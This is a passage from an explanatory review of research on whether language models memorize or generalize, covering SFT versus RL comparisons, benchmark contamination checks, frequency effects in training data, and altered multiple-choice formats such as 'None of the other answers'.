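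They then enlarged the SFT dataset in stages. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced, SFT came close to RL on the other tasks. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions brought it to the same level as RL. Incorrect solutions may help because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps. The best mixture, 90% solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, did better than RL.

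Hou and colleagues attribute the gains to rare solution methods, which a small dataset is likely to miss. They used another model to label the methods in each solution, and found that models trained on larger datasets used the rare ones more often in the tests. This is a correlation, and larger datasets also differ in other ways. The survey by Yu and colleagues also cites several studies in which fewer than a thousand carefully chosen examples substantially improved reasoning, so a large dataset isn't always necessary.

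On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model 45.7%, and the model fine-tuned on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, which suggests that the scorer often failed to find an answer in the required format in the fine-tuned model's output. Part of the gap between the RL-trained and fine-tuned models may therefore reflect how they presented their answers rather than how well they reasoned.

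### What the dispute has settled

"SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" is false as a general claim. SFT with varied labels raised Qwen's score on relabelled Sokoban from 0% to over 84%, and SFT on mathematics improved performance in programming and science. On the shortest-route problems in the previous section, RL never beat the best supervised model. Ren and colleagues compared the two methods on the same mathematics problems with the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. This result doesn't show that SFT is better in general, because the total computation differed and SFT trained on solutions from a larger model.

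The observation behind the slogan has held up better. When the training examples are narrow and the instructions never change, SFT can make a model ignore instructions it used to follow, and RL on equally narrow prompts does much less damage. Anyone fine-tuning a model on a single prompt template should vary whatever might change in use, state it in the prompt, and test the model with labels it hasn't trained on. If the model fails, scoring the same answers by the old labels shows whether it still has the skill.

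The source of the training answers now looks more important than the choice between SFT and RL. A model forgets little during SFT when the answers are close to what it would have written itself. The successes of SFT don't make RL unnecessary, because the best recipes from Lin and colleagues and from Hou and colleagues both rely on solutions written by a model already trained with RL.

It is less clear how far one kind of success predicts another. Some of these experiments test performance with new labels, some test it in new subjects, and some test whether old abilities survive, but none tests all three on the same models. Varied labels did not improve performance on harder puzzles, and the long reasoning that improved science scores also weakened refusals. The models are also small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

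Developers also usually run SFT first and then RL, so the best SFT model isn't necessarily the one they need. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that checkpoints from early in SFT make better starting points for RL, even though later ones may score higher before RL. The eight epochs that worked well for Ren and colleagues could therefore be too many for a model that will go through RL next.

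## Sorting test questions by what the training data contained

Fine-tuning experiments change a model's training and measure the effect. Researchers can also leave the model unchanged, look up each test question in the training data, and compare accuracy on questions that do and don't resemble that data.

### Repeated questions and new answers

This approach to novel answers began with factual question answering. In 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model on thousands of questions and tested it on others from the same source. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel examined three such datasets in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020). Natural Questions and WebQuestions contain search engine queries, and TriviaQA contains questions from trivia websites. All three had random splits and no exact duplicates.

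A program first checked whether each test answer was also an answer in the training set. Annotators then compared 1,000 test questions per dataset with training questions that had similar answers, and marked any that were paraphrases with the same answer. This sorts the test questions into three groups:

| Dataset | Repeated question | New question, seen answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
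| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 31.1% | 36.4% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 38.1% | 28.3% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 30.4% | 42.1% |

In a sample of 100 repeats, 81 differed from the training question by only one or two words. For example, the test set included "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the training set included "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

The next table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that each system answered correctly. BART and the much larger T5-11B are closed-book models, which answer from their weights alone. FiD retrieves 100 Wikipedia passages and reads them before answering. The last system finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

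| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, seen answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| T5-11B | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| FiD | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| Copying the nearest answer | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

Overall, BART was no better than copying. Weighting its three scores by the size of each group shows where its correct answers came from:

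$$0.325\times 67.6+0.311\times 10.2+0.364\times 0.8\approx 22.0+3.2+0.3$$

Repeated questions account for about 86% of this total. The same calculation gives 71% for T5-11B and 46% for FiD. The totals are slightly below the measured scores because the share of repeated questions is estimated from a sample. Without the repeats, BART would have scored about 5% and FiD about 41%, so FiD's score would have been eight times BART's instead of twice.

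The drop from seen answers to new ones is harder to interpret. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are less likely to be in the new-answer group. New answers therefore tend to be rarer, and a model may have learned less about them for that reason alone. Even FiD, which can retrieve the answer, scored 14 points lower on new answers than on seen ones. BART scored only 0.8% on new answers, so it seems to have learned to choose among the training answers, but T5-11B's figures could reflect both this and gaps in what it learned about rarer answers.

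A later experiment avoided the problem by testing two models on the same questions. In *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) trained one version of BART on a mixture of question-answering datasets, and a second on the same mixture plus two datasets that teach simple numerical reasoning. They kept only test questions that were unlike anything in either training set, judging by the similarity of both question and answer. On these questions, the added data improved performance by 9.0% on DROP, which tests numerical reasoning about a passage, and by 25.7% on ROPES, which asks about effects described in a passage. Scores on five other datasets did not change significantly. BART could therefore generalize when the passage contained what it needed, even though it almost never produced a new answer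 from memory.

The three-way split is hard to apply to current models. Users rarely fine-tune them on one set of questions, so the relevant training data is the whole pretraining corpus, which contains nearly every short answer. Researchers therefore now mostly ask how often an answer occurs in the corpus rather than whether it does.

### Counting numbers and facts in a corpus

The first large studies of this kind used models that are now very old. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J-6B, whose training corpus is public, on arithmetic with small numbers. They counted how often each number occurs in the corpus and compared accuracy on questions containing the most frequent tenth of numbers with accuracy on those containing the least frequent tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, average accuracy was 36%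 on multiplication, with a gap of 78 points between the two groups, and 88% on addition, with a gap of 17 points. Even the least frequent numbers occurred millions of times. The gap nearly vanished when the model converted decades to years, which only requires appending a zero.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did the same for facts. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest model they tested, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and over 55% when around 10,000 did. The counts are rough, since in a sample of 300 documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

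Questions about obscure facts might simply be harder. To check this, the researchers looked at people who had answered Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and found that they were most accurate on the rarest facts. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents. It changed little on those that had had few, because the first model had done badly on them too. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, since the questions were the same both times. (The second model also trained on 30% less text, which may account for a little of the drop.)

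This result is about knowledge, though, not overfitting. A model can't work out where Dante was born, so it can only recall the answer or look it up. Giving the model a retrieved document reduced its dependence on frequency. A test can still mislead readers about a model's knowledge if it asks mostly about well-known things. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that most knowledge in web-scale corpora appears infrequently, and that common evaluation practices obscure how models handle this infrequent knowledge.

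### Why a likely answer is easier to produce

Frequency also affects tasks that have a fixed procedure. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted this from the way language models are trained. A model that predicts text has to find a likely output for a given input, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

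The last factor is how likely the output is as a piece of text, whatever the input. This shouldn't matter when decoding a cipher, because only one message could have produced the coded text, so the first factor is zero for every other message. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give some weight to several messages, which gives the more common ones an advantage.

In one of the tests, the correct message spoke of the need to "collaborate with otters", and GPT-4 wrote "others". Suppose the model's grasp of the cipher favours "otters" by 20 to 1, but "others" is 1,000 times more likely in that sentence. The model will then favour "others" by 50 to 1. If it knew the cipher well enough to favour "otters" by 100,000 to 1, it would get the word right. (These numbers are invented, and the researchers don't claim that the network actually performs this calculation.)

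Their main experiments used shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, which online forums often use to hide spoilers, turns "Stay here" into "Fgnl urer". To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and shuffled the words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones, although the steps were identical. It also reversed the order of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time when it was a jumble.

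In another version of the task, the researchers told GPT-4 the size of the shift, gave it an example, and used ordinary sentences as the answers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the web, and GPT-4 scored at least 50% on each of them and below 3% on the other 22. With unfamiliar shifts it sometimes produced a famous quotation, such as the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. The formula predicts this for a model that can barely read the cipher, because the model has almost nothing to guide it except how common the text is.

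Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse. Ascending and descending order of numbers are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order. So sorting in reverse isn't inherently much harder for the model.

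The models in these tests answered without a chain of thought. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Most of the difference between common and rare tasks disappeared. GPT-4 had formed acronyms correctly from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time, whereas o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. A difference reappeared when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", and o1-preview used far more reasoning tokens on second-letter acronyms than on ordinary ones. It was also still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for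 the most likely.

The model dates from September 2024, so these percentages are probably a poor guide to current models. The argument from Bayes' rule suggests that the effect should shrink as a stronger model becomes more certain of each step, and last longest on problems that are difficult for it.

### Frequency effects without memorization

A correlation between accuracy and frequency in the training data doesn't establish that models recall answers instead of working them out, for several reasons.

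Questions that are common in the training data may also be easier. Round numbers such as 10 and 20, for example, are frequent in text and easy to multiply by. This objection applies to the arithmetic results but largely not to the cipher results, since a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3.

A model may also have had more training on the common versions of a procedure. GPT-4 is very unlikely to have seen the coded versions of most of its test sentences, so it is very unlikely to have recalled the answers. It seems to have learned to decode three particular ciphers without learning the general method. A person who can shift letters by 1 and 3 places can also shift them by 2, so this is a failure to generalize, but it isn't memorization of test questions.

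Checking which frequencies predict accuracy can help distinguish these explanations. If a model recalls that 24 times 18 is 432, its accuracy should depend on how often those numbers occur together. If it has practised with 24, the frequency of 24 alone should matter. Razeghi and colleagues found some support for both. In multiplication with two examples, the accuracy gap was 78 points when they sorted questions by the frequency of the first number alone, and 90 points when they used how often that number occurs near the answer. Hartill and colleagues report that Razeghi's team also removed questions whose numbers and answer occur together in a training document. Accuracy on the rest still rose with frequency, so recall can't be the whole explanation.

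### Chess positions from familiar to random

Chess allows a similar comparison for models whose training data is secret, because public databases show which positions people have played and written about. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses three sets of 500 positions. Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. Intermediate positions came from ten random moves by each side and were absent from the database. A program created the unfamiliar positions by placing the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

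The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The table shows how often the move was legal.

| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, both at their lowest reasoning settings, followed the same pattern. At most 2.2% of their moves were illegal on familiar positions, compared with 52% of Gemini's and 72% of Claude's on unfamiliar ones. Claude's 72% is partly due to a length limit that cut off 40% of its answers. Excluding those answers, the figure was 54%.

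The researchers regard illegal moves as their best evidence of a failure to generalize, since the rules are the same in every position. But the player to move is in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must deal with it at once, so a move that would normally be legal often isn't. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions with a check and only 0.9% of those without one, so nearly all of its difficulty was in responding to check. When the researchers excluded positions with checks, the other models still made more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions than in intermediate ones, but the increase was smaller than with checks included. GPT-4o's rate, for example, rose from 33% to 52%.

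Move quality also declined. A chess engine measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and an illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. On unfamiliar positions, even the legal moves of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were no better than random ones. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% on familiar positions, 11% on intermediate ones and 6% on unfamiliar ones.

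With moderate reasoning, the average loss fell from about 846 to 299 on unfamiliar positions and from about 51 to 12 on familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues emphasize that the ratio between the two rose from 16 to 25, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model make better use of what it already remembers. The ratio seems to be weak evidence for this, because the loss on familiar positions was already close to zero, where small changes have a large effect on the ratio. The share of legal moves on unfamiliar positions also rose from 35% to 88%, though reasoning used about 17,000 tokens per position there, compared with 3,400 on familiar ones.

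The study's measure of move quality can't separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, because random positions tend to require exact calculation and the researchers had no human players to compare with. They acknowledge this, and argue that it is hard for a chess position to be unfamiliar without also being structurally odd.

### Sensitivity to small changes in code problems

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open programming models for memorization without searching training data in *Learned or Memorized?*. They assumed that a model that has memorized a problem will do much worse after a small change to its wording, while one that has learned the general skill will decline gradually. They altered each problem in increasingly strong steps, by paraphrasing the instructions or renaming variables in the code, and recorded the largest drop in score between consecutive steps as the model's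 sensitivity. A model with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3 would have a sensitivity of 0.5.

Most models had sensitivities below 0.4 on tests of code writing. StarCoder was an exception, with a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems. Its training data is known to include APPS, which supports the method. But the data also included CodeContest, another of the tests, and the study reports no similarly high sensitivity there.

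Two tests that researchers had suspected of leaking into training data had unexpectedly low sensitivities. Sensitivity was below 0.1 for CVEFixes, a set of security flaws and their fixes, and between 0.2 and 0.4 for Defects4J, a set of bugs in Java programs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other tests of program repair. The study suggests that the models may have generalized from these examples or, less favourably, that a model might see a problem so many times in training that it still recognizes it after small changes. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, because a model that performs poorly on a subject may also fail when the wording changes. Researchers can use the scores to identify combinations of model and test that deserve a closer look, but not to establish what caused the sensitivity.

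### Detecting contamination

Researchers have three common ways to check whether a test has leaked into the training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) applied two of them to nine questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

**Text matching** means searching the training data for the words of a question. Reddy and Karmakar had no access to that data, so they searched the web instead. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This was true of 13.8% of all questions and 18.1% of those in science, technology and mathematics. Philosophy had the highest rate, 67%, but that was six of only nine questions.

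Finding a test question on a web page doesn't prove that a model trained on that page, and failing to find it proves little. Matching also misses paraphrases, as the standard filters did in Olmo 3's data. Hartill and colleagues note that developers who removed matching questions generally found little change in their models' scores. Exposure may have hardly helped, or the remaining questions may have included paraphrases the search missed. The remaining questions might also have been easier or harder than the ones removed.

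The audit also estimates that contamination raised scores by about four points. The researchers calculated this figure by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a constant of 0.4, rather than measuring the effect, so the estimate would have been positive even if exposure had made no difference.

**Restoring a masked option** requires only access to the model. The researchers hide one of the wrong answers to a question, tell the model which answer is correct, and ask it for the exact text of the hidden one. A model that has never seen the question should struggle to guess the wording. The six models in the audit reproduced the hidden answer exactly 14% of the time on average. When the researchers instead hid one word of the question itself, the models restored it 47% of the time. Counting partial matches for the options as well, the researchers flagged 72.5% of the questions as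 memorized.

That figure is almost certainly too high. Models can often guess the hidden word from context, but the audit assumes that chance performance is close to zero because a language has so many words. A model could complete "the boiling point of water at sea level is 100 degrees ___" without having seen the question. Wrong options can be predictable too, as when the visible ones are 2, 4 and 8. A fair baseline would come from newly written questions in the same style, which no model could have seen. The method can also miss contamination, because a model might remember the right answer to a question but not the wrong ones.

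DeepSeek-R1's results look like a scoring fault. It restored no option or word exactly, but had the highest rate of partial matches, at 77%. In another part of the audit, it answered only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring program may have failed to separate the model's answers from the long reasoning around them. Reddy and Karmakar instead interpret the results as a kind of memorization that keeps the concepts but loses the wording, which seems less likely.

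The audit also reworded 100 questions, which lowered average accuracy from 61.5% to 56.4%, or to 54.5% when the new version described key terms instead of naming them. The results varied widely between models, with GPT-4o improving slightly and Qwen3-235B losing about 14 points. These figures are inconsistent with the breakdown by subject, which implies an original accuracy of 66.0% for the same questions and models. Web matches and masked text put the four broad subject groups in the same order, but rewording did not. It lowered accuracy on ethics as much as on any other subject, even though ethics belongs to the humanities, which had the fewest web matches. This conflicts with the researchers' argument that all their methods agree on which subjects are most contaminated.

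**Comparison by date** tests a model on questions published before and after its training data ends. If the model does much better on the older ones, it may have seen them in training. Djiré and colleagues recommend dated versions of tests for this purpose. One of their benchmarks, LBPP, consists of 161 programming problems that were new at its release in July 2024.

The main weakness is that newer questions may be harder. An older model can help to check this. Suppose a model scores 70% on last year's problems and 50% on this year's, while an earlier model, trained before either set existed, scores 55% and 45%. The earlier model can't have seen either set, so its 10-point drop suggests that about half of the newer model's 20-point drop comes from difficulty. (The figures are invented, and the subtraction is only approximate, because a change in difficulty need not affect a strong model and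 a weak one equally.)

The comparison also depends on knowing when the training data ends, but developers may add newer material in later stages of training. If both old and new problems have semantic duplicates in the training data, scores could be the same before and after the cutoff, and the comparison would not detect the duplicates.

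## Changing the answer options or the task format

A researcher who can't search a model's training data can keep a test question and edit its answer options so that the model has almost certainly never seen the correct option as the answer to that question.

### Replacing the correct option

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option of each question with "None of the other answers", which is then the correct choice because every other option is wrong. The table shows this change for the question "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", which Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, consider suitable for this kind of test.

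| Option | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| A | Au (correct) | None of the other answers (correct) |
| B | Ag | Ag |
| C | Fe | Fe |
| D | Cu | Cu |

A model can pick A in the original question without evaluating the other options if its training text often had "gold" near "Au", or if it memorized this question and its answer. Neither association helps with the altered version, because no text links gold to the words "None of the other answers". The model has to determine that Ag, Fe and Cu are all wrong. The change prevents a model from answering by recognizing the right option, but the model can still recall that gold's symbol is Au and detect that Au is missing.

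Sánchez Salido and colleagues used 13,346 questions from MMLU and 950 university entrance questions that had never been public. They gave the models no worked examples and didn't ask them to reason first. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the entrance questions, as a share of the original score. The losses varied enormously between models, as these MMLU results show:

| Model | Original | Altered | Share of accuracy lost |
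|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

Memorization of test questions seems to explain only a small part of the loss, because the models also lost half their accuracy on the unpublished questions, which they can't have memorized. The smaller loss on those questions is what one would expect if the models had memorized parts of MMLU, but the seven-point difference has other possible causes. For example, some of the entrance questions have three options instead of four, which leaves one fewer to rule out.

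A comparison of languages also counts against contamination as the main cause. The researchers expected smaller losses on translated questions, which models are less likely to have seen, and they conclude that the losses were smaller. But their averages show slightly larger losses on the translated questions. The loss on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and the loss on the entrance questions was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

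GPT-3.5-Turbo's 9% is well below the 25% or so that random guessing would score. A model that had only lost access to its memorized answers should do no worse than guessing, so this one must have been avoiding the phrase. Sánchez Salido and colleagues predicted this, since exams often include such an option but seldom make it the correct one. Avoiding it is a shortcut, but it is a different failing from memorizing answers.

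### The same test on medical questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the substitution to 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical test. A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. The researchers asked all six models to reason step by step.

| Model | Original | Altered | Loss |
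|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16.2 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38.2 points |

The three other models lost between 26 and 37 points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few questions. For example, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

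The clinical reasoning isn't quite the same in both versions, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it is and that a model that really reasons should therefore keep its score. In their published example, the option they removed was "Reassurance". A doctor can easily see that reassurance is better than an unnecessary scan, but it is harder to say whether the scan is so inappropriate that "None of the other answers" is a better choice. Answering the altered question requires judging how bad an option must be to count as wrong, as well as comparing the options. The clinician's check makes it less likely that the answer key is wrong, but the study doesn't report how doctors would score on the altered questions.

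### What else the substitution changes

People also do worse when "None of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%. This relative drop of about a third is larger than o3-mini's on MMLU, although the questions were different. The students presumably hadn't memorized the exam, so a drop like this isn't enough to show that a model has memorized a benchmark.

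The substitution can also spoil a question. Tam and colleagues cite an MMLU question that asks for the name of an unborn animal that already has the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", and another option is "an embryo", the stage just before. Without "a fetus", a sensible test-taker might well choose "an embryo". Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter out such questions and checked a sample by hand.

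They then tested 28 models on three versions of the remaining questions. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the originals, 35.0% when "None of the above" replaced the correct option, and 67.4% when it replaced a wrong one. If the models had avoided the phrase, the last version should have been easier than the original, because they would have had only two other wrong options to reject. Accuracy fell instead, so the models must sometimes have chosen the phrase when it was wrong. Avoidance is therefore not a general explanation, though it fits some models. For example, a version of Llama 3 8B scored 63.2% on the originals, 28.5% when the phrase was correct, and 64.1% when it was wrong.

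The wording of the correct option also affects accuracy. GPT-4o-mini chose it 47.6% of the time when it was "None of the above" but only 37.6% of the time when it was "Answer not found". Neither phrase appears in the memorized answer to the question, so memorization can't explain the difference.

Tam and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a mixture of the three versions. When the phrase was correct, supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score from 28.5% to 49.5%, and DPO, which makes a model's correct answers more likely relative to its wrong ones, raised it to 57.7%. When the phrase was wrong, the score fell from 64.1% to about 55% with either method, so much of the gain came from choosing the phrase more readily. But the average of the two scores also rose, from 46% to 52% with supervised fine-tuning and 56% with DPO, so the model became somewhat better at telling when the phrase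 was right. It trained on its own answers, so it probably learned few new facts, and the original 28.5% had understated what it could do.

### Choosing the least wrong option

In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether models can reject wrong options. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in every possible order of the options, which excludes most lucky guesses. They then asked the model about each option separately, to see whether it would judge the option correct. On MMLU questions, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the correct options but rejected only 73% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the correct options and rejected 42% of the wrong ones.

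These models could identify the best option even when they judged several acceptable. That is enough to pass an ordinary multiple-choice test, but rejecting every option is much harder. If GPT-4o rejected each of three wrong options independently 73% of the time, it would reject all three only 39% of the time ($0.73^3\approx0.39$). It did better than this when "None of the above" replaced the correct option, choosing it 60% of the time, perhaps because its errors clustered on certain questions or because it used the absence of the expected answer as a cue.

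Its score rose to 69% when the prompt included examples in which the phrase was the right answer. GPT-3.5's score rose from 24% to 49%, but Llama 3 8B's barely moved from 18%. For some models, then, much of the difficulty comes from a tendency to treat the phrase as wrong, which a few examples can correct.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) varies how plausible the wrong options are to test whether models avoid "none of the above" because of the phrase itself or because of the other options. When the wrong options came from unrelated examples, the models correctly chose "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. With the original wrong options, the rate was 79% to 88% on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and only 7% to 37% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models could clearly choose the phrase, but they often failed to do so when a wrong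 option looked reasonable.

Models may be especially likely to choose familiar names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that when "None of the above" was the correct answer in one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose it only 3.2% of the time and chose a well-known name 67.5% of the time. This seems similar to the effect of frequency on ciphers in the previous section, where a model that was unsure of the answer defaulted to common text.

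*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that keeps the answer options the same and minimally rewrites the question so that a neighbouring option becomes correct. A model that repeats the original answer will fail, but one that is only bad at rejecting every option can still pass. A drawback is that the rewrite may also change the question's difficulty.

### Newer models

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested several models newer than those in the 2024 and 2025 studies on 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten options. They removed the correct option and told the models to answer "ABSTAIN" if none of the remaining options was right. They had first excluded 119 questions with faulty answer keys or a second defensible answer, such as one that offered both 1:04 and 15:60 as the ratio of 15 to 60.

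To make sure a model knew the answer, they looked separately at the questions it had solved in all three attempts at the original version.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Chose a wrong option on questions it had always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 45.5% |

So the failure is much rarer than in the older studies, but it hasn't disappeared. GPT-5 and Gemini ran at low reasoning settings and might do better at higher ones. Each model's percentage also comes from a different set of questions, so small differences between models are hard to interpret.

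The instruction had a large effect. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt gave only the scoring rule, and 9.1% when it also explained what to do if no option was correct. The rule gave 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If $p$ is the probability that a choice is correct, its expected score is

$$4p-(1-p)=5p-1$$

Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever $p$ is above 20%. Without a warning that every option may be wrong, a model could reasonably treat the question as misprinted and pick the closest option. Errors that remain after an explicit warning are better evidence that the model fails to reject wrong options. Changing the penalty to −0.5 or −2 made little difference.

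The failure may be more common outside mathematics. Of the questions it had always solved, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 12.8% in mathematics and 42.2% in a smaller set of MMLU questions from many subjects. The two sets differ in several ways, so Kim and Jung don't treat this as a controlled comparison. But Tam and colleagues also found relatively small losses in mathematics and large ones in subjects such as business ethics. They suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and find that it isn't among the options, whereas in ethics it has to evaluate each option.

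### Option order and layout

Changes that keep the same correct answer can also alter scores. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that models often changed their answer when the options were reordered, and that some models favoured options in particular positions. One remedy is to show each question in every rotation of its options and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. With four options, this reduces the chance of getting a question right by guessing from 1 in 4 to 1 in 256.

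Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tested current models on a larger change of layout. They took groups of five questions about the same passage and pooled all 20 options into one list, from which the model had to assign an answer to each question. The questions and correct answers did not change.

| Model | Ordinary multiple choice | Pooled options |
|---|---|---|
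| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 78.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The best model lost about 3 points and the weakest about 24, and gpt-oss-120b fell behind Gemma 3 12B. To test whether long lists caused the losses, the researchers replaced all the wrong options in each pool with correct answers to questions about other passages. Every model then did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice. The losses therefore came from having more plausible wrong answers. In the ordinary format, weaker models had answered some questions correctly by eliminating a few poor options.

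Layout also affects how often a model answers a question when the correct answer is missing. The researchers removed the answers to two of the five questions in each group. Qwen3-8B still answered 99.8% of these questions in the pooled version, but only 45.7% when each question had its own options, including "none of these". However, the "none of these" option also led it to decline 18.9% of the questions that did have an answer, compared with none in the pooled version. The difference between layouts was much smaller for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which answered 16.7% of the unanswerable questions in the pooled version and 10.3% with separate options. All the models answered with little or no prior reasoning, so these figures probably overstate the problem at normal settings.

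### Defining a concept and using it

A more drastic change of format keeps only the underlying concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, the Nash equilibrium and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept and then did three further tasks:

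- Classification: decide whether a given text or game is an example of the concept.
- Generation: write an example that meets certain conditions.
- Editing: change an example so that it does or doesn't fit the concept.

The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then calculated a "potemkin rate", based on the share of further tasks a model got wrong after giving a correct definition. The average rate was 55% for classification and 40% for both generation and editing. The classification rate is doubled so that random guessing between "yes" and "no" would score 100%, which means the models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

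In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues use these results to argue against testing models with exams written for people. An exam can test understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if no person who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person does, and so pass the keystone questions but fail elsewhere.

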